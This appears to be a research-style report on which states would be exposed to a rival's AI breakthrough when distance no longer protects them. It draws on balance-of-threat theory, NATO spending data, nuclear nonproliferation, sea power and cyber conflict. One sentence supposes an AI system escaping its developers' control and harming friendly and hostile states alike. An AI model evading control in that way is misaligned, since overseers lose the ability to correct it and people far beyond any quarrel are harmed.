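# How exposed states are to a rival's AI breakthrough when distance does not protect them

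## What balance-of-threat theory says and why distance matters in it

Balance-of-threat theory is an international relations theory about how states choose their allies. Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, set it out in a 1985 article, the 1987 book *The Origins of Alliances*, and a 1988 article. He argues that states resist whichever state threatens them most, which is not always the strongest one, and that nearness makes a state more threatening.

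That last point is close to obvious for armies. Tanks have to drive to their target, so neighbouring states meet them first and have the most reason to arm, look for allies and pay to have the army stopped. If a state on another continent built AI systems far superior to everyone else's, and could use them to break into computer networks, design weapons or outcompete foreign industries, its neighbours would not obviously be the first affected, and it is unclear who would be. Walt has left the question open. In an interview, Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), he named AI as a development whose effect on world politics scholars had yet to work out.

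### Threat instead of power

Walt developed balance-of-threat theory as a correction to the balance-of-power theory of Kenneth Waltz, under whom he had studied. Waltz held that states, having no world government to protect them, fear any state that grows too strong and side against it. In his words, secondary states that are free to choose "flock to the weaker side". Cold War alliances did not fit this theory. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, according to Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), and American naval and air power were far superior. If states feared power alone, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan should have joined Moscow to contain Washington. They allied with Washington instead, and by the 1980s the American coalition had more than three times the economic output of the Soviet one and nearly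 twice the population.

Walt explains the anomaly by dividing threat into four sources. Aggregate power is a state's total resources, such as its population, economy and armed forces. Proximity is how close it is. Offensive capability is how well its forces suit conquest, rather than how large they are. Perceived intentions are what other states believe it wants, especially whether it seems determined to overturn the existing order. Only aggregate power made the United States the greater threat. The Soviet Union was poorer but, as Walt told Fletcher Security Review, it was close to the other states of Eurasia while America was far away, and it had an aggressive ideology and a military suited to conquest.

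Walt doesn't assign weights to the four factors. He concedes that a balance of threats would be difficult to measure, but adds that a balance of power is no easier. Without a formula, one can't set the distance term to zero and calculate which states are still in danger, so the answer depends on why Walt included distance in the theory.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

A state that faces a threat can balance or bandwagon. Balancing means resisting the threatening state, either by building up one's own forces or by allying with others. The think tank Defense Priorities calls these internal and external balancing. Bandwagoning means aligning with the threatening or stronger state, usually for safety, though Randall Schweller argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that states also do it for gain.

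In *Exploring Alliance Formation*, the opening chapter of the 1987 book, Walt finds balancing far more common than bandwagoning. He had given the reasons in the 1985 article, which a blog summary, *Walt: Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (2008), quotes. A state that joins the dominant power has to trust in that power's "continued benevolence", so it is safer to join partners too weak to dominate their allies. A new ally also has more influence on the more vulnerable side.

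Iran after the Second World War is one of the four cases in the 1988 article, alongside Turkey, India and Pakistan. Soviet troops stayed in Iran after the British and Americans had left, and separatist republics held Azerbaijan and the Kurdish area. The prime minister, Qavam, first tried conciliation, agreeing to an oil deal with Moscow and inviting three members of the communist Tudeh party into the cabinet. He and the shah also kept asking the American ambassador what specific help the United States would give, and got cautious advice. On 17 October 1946 the shah ordered the Tudeh ministers out. Eleven days later the United States announced a sale of several million dollars of military equipment, and Iran then restored its authority in Azerbaijan. Some historians credit the ambassador's private pressure for the change in policy, but Walt points out that Qavam was already considering a sharp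 change in September. On that reading, Iran balanced against the neighboring Soviet Union and sought help from the distant United States, but acted before it could count on that help.

Nearness can also push a weak state towards the power it fears. *Do states align with or against the power they fear the most?* (The American Interest, 2017) retells Thucydides' account of a debate at Camarina, a small Sicilian city that both Athens and Syracuse courted during the Peloponnesian War. The Syracusan speaker argued that Camarina should join Syracuse because Athens was far away, Syracuse was nearby, and a victorious Syracuse would retaliate against anyone who had helped Athens. The Athenian envoy, Euphemus, agreed that Syracuse was the nearer and greater danger, but argued that Camarina should therefore side with Athens. Camarina stayed neutral, then sent troops to help Syracuse once the war had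 turned against Athens.

Walt's conditions for bandwagoning fit the episode fairly well. Wikisum's online notes on *The Origins of Alliances* list appeasement, a lack of available allies, and a war already in progress. The pull toward bandwagoning is strongest on a frontline state, one close enough to a threat to suffer first if it is carried out. Urho Kekkonen, later Finland's president, argued for accommodation with the Soviet Union on this ground. He said that a Finland allied to another great power would stand permanent guard at the Russian border, and the enemy would overrun it first. The strategy's weakness is credibility. Members of a balancing alliance help each other because each is defending itself, whereas a bandwagoning state needs costly proof that its larger partner will not turn on it.

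### What nearness stands for

Proximity is on Walt's list because several different things go with it, and they can come apart.

The best known is the cost of carrying force over distance. Kenneth Boulding, an economist and peace activist, named it the loss-of-strength gradient in 1962: the rate at which a state's usable military power falls with distance from home. Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, describes Boulding's basic diagram, which a little algebra can restate. Let state A have strength H at home and state B have strength K. Let D be the distance between them, and let A lose c units of strength with every kilometre. When A's forces reach B, they can bring H − cD to bear. If that still exceeds K, then A is stronger than B even on B's own ground, and B is not, in Boulding's term, "unconditionally viable". The condition rearranges to

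D < (H − K) / c

which describes a radius of danger around A. Take H as 100, K as 60, and a loss of one unit per 100 kilometres. A can then overpower B anywhere within 4,000 kilometres. Halve the gradient and the radius doubles to 8,000. As c approaches zero the radius grows without limit, and every state weaker than A is within reach wherever it lies. The numbers are only an illustration. Boulding himself came to think it "virtually impossible" to construct a variable for power.

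The gradient changes with technology and money. *Going the Distance*, which uses data from 1870 to 1936, argues that states send their forces farther and more often as the cost of doing so falls or as their wealth grows. Forward bases also reduce the effect of distance. According to Military Strategy Magazine, Boulding thought it made more sense for the United States to station forces in Europe than to add to its total stock of weapons, especially nuclear ones. Distance still makes conquest much harder. Christopher McCallion, writing for Defense Priorities, argues that distance and current military technology together favour the defender, and that water obstructs even the most powerful states.

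Distance also gives a state warning time, which is separate from its effect on cost. King Leopold III defended Belgium's neutrality between the wars by arguing that even prompt allied help would come only after an invader had struck, and that the first blow would be overwhelming. A state a thousand kilometres from its enemy has time to see what the enemy does before responding.

Neighbouring states also have more occasions for friction, because they share borders they can dispute and deal with each other constantly. Pickering summarises the research on distance and war in three analogies: boxers cannot fight unless they can reach each other, next-door neighbours quarrel more than people several houses apart, and a boil on one's own neck is more worrying than a famine in China. Only the first analogy is about reach. The third is about attention, and 19FortyFive similarly describes a loss-of-interest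 gradient, in which resolve weakens with distance, alongside a loss-of-information gradient, in which states know less about what a more distant rival is doing.

There is good evidence that distance matters for war. Pickering tested ten ways of measuring it, from the gap between capitals to the shortest distance between borders, on 553,274 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1946 to 2001. War occurred in 294 of them. Distance remained an important variable, and each of the ten measures could be significant. This correlation cannot show whether reach, warning, territory or friction produces the effect, because all four vary with distance, though for armies it hardly matters which one does.

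A technology can remove some of the reasons distance matters and leave others in place. The plainest example is the intercontinental missile, which can hit a target 9,000 kilometres away about as surely as one 6,000 kilometres away. For that weapon c, the rate at which strength falls with distance, is close to zero, and warning time shrinks to well under an hour for near and far states alike. But missiles did not settle disputed borders or ease friction between neighbours. AI that did its damage through networks and markets would be similar. Proximity would no longer determine which states its owner could hurt, though it would still help predict which ones its owner has a quarrel with.

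### The question once distance drops out

In this report, an AI breakthrough is an advance that puts one state's AI well ahead of every other state's and that the others cannot copy quickly. The leader is the state that has the breakthrough or is closest to it. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on other states, including nuclear-armed ones. Whether AI could give a state that large a lead is disputed, but a breakthrough that fell well short of it could still do another state serious harm.

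Exposure is how much a state stands to lose if another state achieves an AI breakthrough, minus what it stands to gain. It differs from threat in Walt's sense because a state might have real grounds to fear the leader and still gain more than it loses, through cheap access to the leader's systems or protection against a local enemy. Exposure also depends on who the leader is, so a state has no single level of exposure to AI in general. If the United States had the breakthrough, the leader would be Japan's ally and China's rival. If China had it, the leader would be Japan's rival and Pakistan's longtime friend.

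When distance does not protect states, proximity drops out of Walt's list of threat sources. The leader's aggregate power is the same for Japan, Brazil and Kenya, and its offensive capability is nearly the same, apart from differences in how well each target can defend itself. These two sources set the general level of alarm but do little to distinguish the more endangered states from the less. In Walt's scheme, that distinction rested mostly on proximity and perceived intentions, so without proximity it rests almost entirely on perceived intentions.

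Perceived intentions can matter a good deal. Finland and Sweden gave up long traditions of neutrality to join NATO, and Walt's explanation is that Russia, though no more powerful than the Soviet Union had been, looked more dangerous and more willing to take risks. Their distance from Russia had not changed. But both countries are close to Russia, and the same conduct did not lead South American states to look for allies. The case is evidence that intentions matter among states already within reach, but it does not show that intentions can rank every state in the world.

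The nearest precedent for a leader far stronger than every other state is the United States after the Cold War. Walt (2000), in *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, asked why other states had made so little effort to balance against it. He combined balance-of-threat theory with the theory of collective goods, in which each state would rather leave resistance to others. Walt (2009), in *Alliances in a unipolar World*, judged serious military balancing unlikely unless the dominant power began a major effort to expand, and expected weaker states to ally with it against threats closer to home. But the United States was also an ocean away from most of the states that might have resisted it. If distance helped make American power tolerable, then the fact that states did little balancing in those decades is a poor guide to how they would react to a leader whose reach does not fade with distance.

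Judging a threat by intentions alone also has weaknesses. A state can only guess what a leader will want in the future, and the leader's aims may change once it has the means to pursue larger ones. Some kinds of harm would not depend on intentions at all. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could damage the leader's friends as badly as its enemies. Intentions also don't determine how much a state has to lose. If two states face the same hostile leader, and only one runs its banks and hospitals on the leader's software, that state has more to lose.

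Power, offensive capability and perceived intentions may still be enough to predict which states will feel threatened, or the theory may need another factor to replace distance. That factor would have to vary from state to state, as distance does. The obvious candidates are what a state buys from the country leading in AI, who guarantees the state's security, and which of its local enemies the leading country might arm.

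## Who pays against nearby armies and nuclear programmes

Defence budgets are a rough measure of what states will pay to resist a threat, and within NATO the states nearest to Russia spend the largest shares of their GDP. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), a Tallinn think tank's summary of NATO's latest estimates, puts core defence spending in 2026 at 5.33% of GDP in Lithuania, 5.11% in Estonia, 4.92% in Latvia and 4.68% in Poland. Ten allies are only slightly above 2%, and Slovenia, at 1.61%, is the only one below it. The biggest western European economies are nearer the bottom of the range, with Germany at 2.69%, Britain at 2.56% and France at 2.2%, according to Lrytas' *NATO skelbia narių išlaidas gynybai pagal BVP* (2026), a Lithuanian news report on the same data.

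NATO (2026) defines core defence spending as what a national government pays for its own armed forces, those of other allies or the alliance as a whole. It includes military pensions and research but not civil defence.

Increases in defence spending follow a similar pattern. Poland, the three Baltic states, Norway and Denmark have made some of the biggest increases over the past decade, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026), and their budgets rose sharply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. All except Denmark border Russia, counting the exclave of Kaliningrad.

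Greece is an exception to the pattern of NATO allies spending more on defence the closer they are to Moscow. Athens is some 2,200 kilometres from Moscow, yet Greece will spend 3.65% of GDP in 2026, more than any ally except the Baltic states and Poland. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports that Greece was also the only ally that did not raise defence spending faster than inflation between 2022 and 2025, during the war in Ukraine. The usual explanation for Greece's high spending is Turkey, a fellow NATO member with which it has long-running disputes over the Aegean Sea and Cyprus. Researchers who assumed every ally feared Russia most would therefore miss that Greece is also arming against a neighbour.

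The United States is a harder case. It spends 3.17% of GDP on defence and is an ocean away from Russia. But its defence budget also pays for forces in Asia and the Middle East, and Rens van Dam, a researcher at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), points out that the country has undertaken many military operations mainly to preserve American primacy.

Defence budgets depend on public finances and American pressure as well as fear. The National notes that Germany and many Nordic and eastern European countries have room to borrow or spend more, while Britain, France, Italy and Spain are struggling to. Allies also want to satisfy Washington, which has pressed them for years to take over more of their own defence. Frontline states that depend on American help have a particular reason to do so, so Estonia may be spending some of its 5.11% to keep an ally as well as to deter an enemy.

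### Distance as a formula

A simple formula for the threat that a rival poses to a given state is

T = M / d^a

where M is the rival's power, d is the distance to it, and a is how fast the rival's power fades with distance. The exponent a does the same job as Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient, except that the threat shrinks by a fixed proportion whenever the distance doubles, instead of by a fixed amount per kilometre.

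Tallinn is about 867 kilometres from Moscow in a straight line, and Lisbon about 3,906. Lisbon is 4.5 times as far away, so the threat to Tallinn is 4.5^a times the threat to Lisbon for any value of M. In the table, M is 100 and distance is in thousands of kilometres.

| a | Threat to Tallinn | Threat to Lisbon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 133 | 6.6 | 20.3 |
| 1 | 115 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 107 | 50.6 | 2.1 |
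| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Defence budgets give another way to estimate a. NATO's 2026 estimate for Portugal is 2.10% of GDP, according to the text of Lusa's *NATO estimates national defence spending at 2.01% of GDP* (2026), whose headline seems to transpose the digits. Estonia's share is 2.4 times as large. If states spent in proportion to the threat, a would have to be about 0.6.

The formula describes the contrast between the Baltic and Atlantic coasts fairly well, but it is a poor guide to the countries in between. Ljubljana is roughly 1,930 kilometres from Moscow, half as far as Lisbon is, so with the same exponent Slovenia should spend about 3.2% of GDP on defence. It spends half that, which is less than Portugal spends.

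### A test on thirty years of budgets

*Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future* (Runje and Kotarski, *Business Systems Research*, 2026) is a statistical study of NATO budgets from 1990 to 2019 that includes a term of this kind. The term multiplies the logarithm of Russia's military spending by the inverse of the distance from each ally's capital to Moscow, which amounts to setting a at 1. Each country enters the data in the year it joined NATO. The study uses five models, each with between 494 and 634 yearly observations. Each model has a different measure of a country's economic size or capabilities, but all five include the same security variables: the threat term, exposed borders, terrorism and armed conflicts between non-state groups.

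The threat term was not statistically significant in any of the models. Its coefficient ranged from 0.0011 to 0.0057, with standard errors about as large or larger. Economic size predicted military spending much better. In the model that used GDP, a 1% rise in a country's GDP was associated with a 0.84% rise in its military spending.

This result is only limited evidence against the idea that nearness determines who pays, because the test was narrow. The models use two-way fixed effects, which set one baseline for each country and another for each year. If Estonia spends more than Portugal every year because it is next to Russia, Estonia's baseline absorbs that difference and the threat term does not capture it. The year baselines likewise absorb any response to Russian spending that all allies share. The threat term therefore measures only whether nearby allies raise their budgets by *more*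 than distant ones when Russia spends more.

Even on that question the result is imprecise. In the model with the largest coefficient, a one-unit rise in the threat term is associated with a change in military spending of between −0.4% and +1.6% (95% confidence interval). The term has a standard deviation of about 18 units across the sample, and a difference of that size could mean anything from about 7% less spending to about 33% more, so the estimate can't rule out a large effect.

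Runje and Kotarski suggest that the null result may also arise because distance between capitals does not account for Russian forces in Kaliningrad or the reach of Russian ships and aircraft, and because defence budgets adjust slowly and unevenly to outside shocks. Their data also end three years before the invasion of Ukraine, and so omit the period when the eastern allies' budgets rose most.

One geographical variable, the length of an ally's exposed borders, did have a consistent effect. Exposed borders are a country's coastline plus its land borders with countries outside NATO, and a 10% increase in their length was associated with a little over 2% more military spending in all five models. Because the models compare each country with itself over time, this result comes from changes in NATO's membership. When Lithuania joined in 2004, for example, Poland's border with it stopped counting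 as exposed. The finding supports the view that states pay to guard territory, but it provides little evidence about nearness to Russia, since a kilometre of Portugal's Atlantic coast counts as much as a kilometre of Estonia's eastern border.

### Using distance to set fair shares

Van Dam and Loek Groot instead use distance to work out what each European ally *should* pay. They start from the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl's idea that people should pay for a shared good according to how much they benefit from it. A country's willingness to pay is hard to observe, so they estimate it from its GDP and its proximity to Moscow. They then set each country's share of Europe's total defence bill based on both.

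In one model, European NATO as a whole spends 3.5% of GDP on defence in 2035, and the total is divided between its members. The Baltic states and Finland would pay the highest percentages of GDP, and Portugal, Iceland and Spain the lowest. Poland already spends nearly what the model would require of it in 2035. Germany has the largest shortfall in absolute terms.

Distance strongly affects each country's share of the cost. In a simplified example, two countries have equal GDPs, but one is as far from Moscow as Tallinn and the other as far as Lisbon. If each is weighted by the inverse of its distance, the nearer country would pay 82% of their joint bill and the farther one 18%. Van Dam and Groot's projection applies the same principle to all the European allies.

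The model's weakness is that it uses proximity as a proxy for threat perception, so it can't show that nearer states value protection more. Van Dam acknowledges that the main difficulty is learning countries' honest preferences, because a state that expects to pay according to its fears has a reason to understate them. The model would also fit Greece poorly, since Greece's distance from Moscow has little to do with its fear of Turkey.

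Historical evidence for the model is limited. In a thesis on European NATO budgets from 1960 to 2024, van Dam (2025) compared a cooperative model, in which allies pay Lindahl shares, with a non-cooperative one, in which each ally sets its budget based on what the others spend. Both models included proximity to Moscow. The thesis found no stable long-term relationship between budgets and their supposed causes.

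### What happens when a is zero

When a is zero, the formula becomes T = M, because any number raised to the power of zero is 1. Tallinn and Lisbon then face the same threat, which can still be large. In the table, Lisbon's figure is almost four times as high when a is 0 as when a is 1. States might well pay a great deal to resist such a rival, but distance would no longer explain why some paid more than others.

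If distance made no difference, Runje and Kotarski's threat term would shrink to Russian military spending alone, which is the same for every ally in a given year. The year baselines would absorb it, so its effect couldn't be estimated. The distance weights in a Lindahl scheme would also be equal, so shares would depend only on GDP and every country would pay the same percentage, which is in effect NATO's flat 3.5% target. Van Dam considers a flat rate hard to justify when the threat is Russia, because the allies don't face equal danger from it. For a rival whose reach didn't fade with distance, a flat rate would be the natural starting point, and anyone who wanted a particular state to pay more would need a reason other than geography.

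### Who tries to stop a nuclear programme

Nuclear programmes resemble an AI breakthrough more than armies do, because the states that oppose them are trying to stop another state from acquiring a capability rather than arming against forces that already exist. A few neighbours have acted against such programmes, but the United States, one of their most active opponents, is far from nearly all of them.

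In "Force or Friendship?" (2014), Matthew Kroenig tested two explanations for why states oppose nuclear proliferation. Political relationship theory holds that states oppose it by their enemies and are less concerned when their friends get nuclear weapons. Power-projection theory holds that states oppose it by any country against which they could use military force, because a nuclear-armed country is much more dangerous to attack or threaten. A state that couldn't use force against the country has less reason to object, and may even help it. Kroenig compared both theories with the great powers' nonproliferation policies from 1945 to 2000. He found some support for each, but power-projection theory fit the policies significantly better.

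Kroenig (2009), in *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, explains why the spread of nuclear weapons can hurt strong states more than weak ones. A strong state mainly loses freedom of action. Before a country has the bomb, a strong state can invade it, or get its way by threatening to. Afterwards, either course risks nuclear war. A weak state never had these options and so doesn't lose them. It may even benefit, because the new weapons restrain powers stronger than itself.

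Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig's 2010 book, lists several other ways the spread of nuclear weapons can harm a state with wide military reach. A new nuclear state may become bolder in its region and draw the strong state into a local dispute. Allies may doubt that their protector would still fight for them, as de Gaulle did when he asked whether Washington would trade New York for Paris. Other countries may want the bomb too.

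Distance still matters in Kroenig's theory, but in the opposite direction. T = M / d^a measures how much of a *rival's* power reaches the state that feels threatened, whereas Kroenig's theory depends on how much power a state that *opposes* a nuclear programme can bring to bear on the country trying to build the bomb. For example, a distant power might have a strength of 100 and be 10,000 kilometres from that country, while a weak neighbour has a strength of 5 and is 1,000 kilometres away. If a is 0.5 for both, with distance in thousands of kilometres, the distant power can bring about 32 units to bear and the neighbour only 5. The distant power therefore has more freedom of action to lose, and more reason to try to stop the programme. If a were 2, the distant power could deliver just 1 unit and the order would be reversed. The theory applies so well to the United States because its bases,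 ships and aircraft keep its power from fading much with distance.

Countries close to a nuclear programme do not necessarily act against it. China borders Pakistan, yet from the mid-1980s it gave Pakistan blueprints for a nuclear weapon and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The two countries had common adversaries in India and the Soviet Union. In 2026 the United States and Israel, neither of which borders Iran, led military action against it, with its nuclear programme as one of several justifications. Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026) reports that President Trump was dissatisfied with how much the NATO allies had contributed. Most of those allies are much closer to Iran than the United States is.

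Friendship matters more in other cases. The Soviet Union could have sent forces into China, so according to power-projection theory it should have opposed a Chinese bomb. Instead it built a plutonium facility and an enrichment plant there and supplied a prototype weapon, because it regarded the United States as the greater problem. The friendship didn't last, and by the late 1960s Moscow was considering an attack on China's nuclear arsenal. The United States made a similar choice over Pakistan. Toby Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, recalls that Washington overlooked the Pakistani programme in the 1980s to get help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan later became a source of nuclear technology for North Korea, Iran and Libya, and it is reportedly developing long-range missiles that some American officials think are meant to deter the United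 States.

Dalton argues that even a loyal ally's bomb would be dangerous for the United States. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, Japan would expect American support. China would plan for that support, and might strike American forces in the region and perhaps the United States itself. William Foster, an American official, made the same point in 1965, when he doubted that a country with "world-wide commitments" could stay out of any conflict in which nuclear weapons mattered. On this view, the United States is at risk because of its commitments, and a country equally far from Japan that had promised to defend nobody would have much less to worry about.

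Kroenig's test is a limited guide to which states would commit resources against an AI project. It covers only great powers, so it can't show what a country like Portugal or Kenya would do. The reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly also thinks Kroenig underrates money as a motive for spreading nuclear technology, and points to North Korea's help for Syria and Russia's for Iran. The reviewer adds that nuclear terrorism could threaten states that have no military reach.

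A more basic difference is what the two capabilities can be used for. Nuclear weapons are much better at deterring an attack than at conquering or running another country, so weak states need not worry much about a distant country's bomb. An AI breakthrough might also restrain strong states, for instance by making American or Chinese forces easier to defeat, and the states with the longest military reach would again have the most to lose from that. But if it also gave its owner easy ways to coerce or exploit other countries, weak states would have reason to fear it too, even though they have little freedom of action to lose.

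## What sea power and cyber attacks show about threats that travel far

Navies and computer networks let a state reach others far beyond its borders, and both have existed long enough to leave a record of how states behave. The history of sea power provides evidence about whether other states join forces against a dominant power with a long reach, while past cyber attacks provide evidence about which targets states choose when distance is almost no obstacle.

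### Five centuries of alliances

In Europe, the states that came closest to dominating the continent, such as Napoleon's France, met coalitions of other great powers. Many scholars were therefore puzzled that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War. Levy and Thompson (2010) argue in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* that this is unsurprising, because balance-of-power theory describes continental systems like Europe's, where the leading states are land powers, and was never true of the global maritime system.

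They test this on great-power alliances over five centuries, treating the European and maritime systems separately. In Europe, the potential target of a coalition is the dominant land power. In the maritime system, it is the leading sea power, which has usually also been the leading economy: the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States today. For each system, they examine how often other great powers allied against the leader and how large those coalitions were. For the maritime system, they also compare these coalitions with the alliances great powers made *with* the leader.

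Great powers often balanced against the leading power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval power became more concentrated in one state, coalitions against that state became fewer and smaller. Alliances with the leading sea power were also larger and more frequent than alliances against it. If power alone frightened other states, a bigger naval lead should have met more resistance, but it met less.

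An earlier conference paper by Levy and Thompson (2007), *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, reports that great powers balanced against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe but not against weaker leading land powers. Great powers did not respond the same way to sea powers that came equally close to dominance in the global system.

Levy and Thompson, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Thinking About a Day Without Sea Power*, conclude that the many strong states that allied with the United States during and after the Cold War were following this five-century pattern. Walt instead attributes the Cold War alliances to the Soviet Union's nearness, forces and intentions. The Cold War can't show which explanation is better, because the United States was both the more distant superpower and the sea power.

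### Markets instead of territory

Levy and Thompson's explanation is that states most want to protect their territory and political order, and a large army threatens both. It can occupy land and replace the government. Sea powers keep smaller armies and have less to gain from conquest, since they build navies mainly to protect and expand trade. Other states may resent a sea power's hold on distant markets, but Levy and Thompson consider this grievance minor compared with the fear of invasion. They cite the writer Norman Angell, who argued in 1915 that the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism" because the latter "does not encroach on social and political freedom and militarism does."

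Great powers also had reasons to seek out the leading sea power. It could support them against the dominant land power or another old rival, and it offered access to the largest economy and the trading system built around it. If war was coming, the sea power's allies could hope for a share of the spoils.

A state's neighbours may matter as much here as the sea power's aims. In *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, a doctoral thesis that tests its theory on European cases from 1683 to 1913, Frendem (2016) argues that great powers face two dangers at once. A potential hegemon might subjugate them all, and a neighbour might take a province. Losses to neighbours are much more common and can be just as serious. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided all of Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Resisting the potential hegemon uses resources a state needs against its neighbours and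 gives those neighbours a chance to ally with the hegemon. Joining the potential hegemon protects a state from its neighbours but makes hegemony more likely.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if the hegemon dominated it and 40 if a neighbour defeated it. If the state resists the hegemon, it has a 10% chance of being dominated and a 30% chance of losing to the neighbour, so its expected loss is 10 + 12 = 22. If it joins the hegemon, the chances are 15% and 5%, and the expected loss is 15 + 2 = 17. The state does better to join, even though domination is by far the worse outcome. But if joining raised the chance of domination to 25%, the expected loss would be 27 and the state would do better to resist. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Frendem's rule, which doesn't require the state to think the hegemon harmless.

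Frendem also argues that offshore states, those separated from other great powers by water, actively try to keep coalitions from forming. They promise support to some continental powers and threaten others with enmity, a strategy Frendem calls "divide and deter". British diplomacy, and not only other states' indifference to British power, may therefore help explain why few coalitions formed against Britain.

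### Objections to the sea-power finding

David Blagden, an international relations scholar, challenged Levy and Thompson in a published exchange in 2011. One of his objections is that other states might have left an island power alone because of its location, whether or not it chose to build a navy. Water protected Britain from continental armies and made it hard for Britain to conquer the continent.

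The Dutch Republic was a leading sea power with land borders. In 1672 England and France attacked it together. England was a naval and commercial rival, which fits Levy and Thompson's view that sea powers threaten each other more than they threaten land powers. France, however, invaded by land and occupied much of the country. One war can't settle the matter, but this one suggests that trading by sea was not enough to keep a state safe from a coalition.

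Blagden also points out that a state can ally with the leader while arming against it. A count of alliances would record such a state as a supporter. A state can also resist the sea power without joining any coalition. Mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles can keep a fleet away from a coast for much less than the cost of a matching fleet, and Blagden counts buying them as balancing. Levy and Thompson's finding about alliances still holds, since great powers allied with the leader more often than against it. But these two objections make the small number of coalitions weaker evidence that states did little to resist.

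States have sometimes openly tried to balance power at sea. In *The Balance of Sea Power in the Early Modern Era (1648–1713)*, Janžekovič (2024) compares ship lists, treaties and political writings from England, France and the Dutch Republic. Governments counted one another's warships and guns, and England and the Dutch Republic tried to fix the ratio between their fleets in their alliance treaties. When France mounted a serious naval challenge in the war of 1688 to 1697, the two fought it as allies. A century later, Napoleon's publicist, the Comte d'Hauterive, called for Europe to unite against English naval supremacy.

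Hauterive's appeal largely failed, and the major coalitions of the following years formed against Napoleon. The seventeenth-century evidence is harder to dismiss, but it mostly concerns states that were competing for control of the sea. It is compatible with a narrower version of Levy and Thompson's claim, that most land powers do not resist the leading sea power, although its naval rivals do.

A more important limit is that the study covers only great powers. Levy and Thompson say that economic dominance did not require political control over other great powers, and that sea powers seldom infringed the sovereignty of leading states in more developed regions. Elsewhere they often did. Britain reached India by sea, first to trade, and came to rule it, so an Indian ruler in 1800 would have had little reason to agree with Angell about marinism. Sea powers left strong states alone at least partly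 because they were too difficult to conquer, and where conquest was easy they often took territory as well as markets.

### Cyber attacks follow existing quarrels

A navy still has to sail to its target, and it can't sail inland. A cyber attack can reach a computer on another continent about as easily as one across the border. If reach were all that mattered, distance would have no effect on who attacks whom.

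Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11*, collected the known cyber attacks between rival states. They found 110 incidents (individual operations), which they grouped into 45 disputes. Only 20 of 126 active rivalries, or 16%, involved any cyber conflict, and most of the disputes were regional. They had predicted that states would use cyber weapons with restraint and mainly within their own regions, and both results fit that prediction.

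The regional pattern is weaker evidence for an effect of distance than it first appears, because rivals tend to be neighbours. If 80% of all rivalries and 75% of cyber disputes were regional, most disputes would be regional, yet a regional rivalry would be less likely than a distant one to produce a dispute. Isolating the effect of distance would require comparing near rivals with distant rivals that are equally hostile. The finding does show that a weapon with almost unlimited range did not spread conflict evenly around the world in its first decade.

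The cases behind the data suggest why. In a roundtable by Choucri, Burton and colleagues (2016) on Valeriano and Maness's later book, Joe Burton describes how cyber disputes grow out of older ones. Hackers based in Russia attacked Estonia in 2007 after it removed the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war monument, in a dispute that went back to the Second World War. In 2012 attackers, probably Iranian, wiped 30,000 hard drives at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Iran and Saudi Arabia face each other across the Gulf and were already on bad terms.

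Stuxnet, a cyber attack on Iran, came out of decades of hostility between Iran, the United States and Israel. Existing quarrels explain it as easily as they explain the cyber attacks on Estonia. If proximity were the main cause of cyber attacks, Stuxnet would be an anomaly, because the United States is far from Iran.

Later data support this. An extended version of Valeriano and Maness's dataset can be matched with records of physical hostility, from shows of force to fighting, between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Counting each direction separately, one state launched at least one cyber operation against another in 42 cases. In about 35 of them, the attacker also took hostile physical action against the same target. But of 110 cases of physical hostility, only about 35 also involved a cyber operation.

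Proximity is a weaker predictor in these later records. Some physical conflicts were purely local. Venezuela and Colombia, for example, had no hostile links to other states in the data. But all 26 states involved in cyber operations belonged to a single connected network, in which Russia, the United States and China were prominent attackers. Russia often used both cyber and physical means against its neighbours, while American and Chinese rivalries and cyber operations extended much farther. An existing quarrel therefore seems to predict a cyber attack better than proximity does, and proximity matters mainly because it helps to produce quarrels.

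This evidence has gaps. Jon Lindsay, another reviewer in the roundtable, criticises its restriction to pairs of rival states, which leaves out attacks on non-rivals. The records also depend on attacks becoming public, so they probably miss successful espionage. And attacks can harm more than their intended target. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which several Western governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from neighbouring Ukraine and caused heavy losses at firms with no part in the two countries' quarrel, such as the Danish shipping company Maersk.

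### Whether an AI leader would resemble a sea power

The economics of advanced AI fairly closely resemble those of sea power. According to the model in *Sea Power*, a Mercatus Center paper, naval power is more concentrated than land power because fleets have high fixed costs. Developing the most advanced AI also has high fixed costs, in chips, data centres and researchers, so few states can expect to compete. A country that led in AI could earn a great deal from selling access to its systems, as sea powers did from trade, so it would have a reason to keep its customers prosperous and friendly.

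If states responded to a leader in AI as they did to sea powers, many would seek its support against an enemy closer to home. Resistance would come mainly from the next most capable states, as it did among the naval powers of the seventeenth century. A breakthrough by either the United States or China would alarm the other most, while most other governments would seek favorable terms with the leader. The model in *Sea Power* also accounts for periodic surges in naval competition, so concentrating AI capability in a few states would not necessarily make competition between them peaceful.

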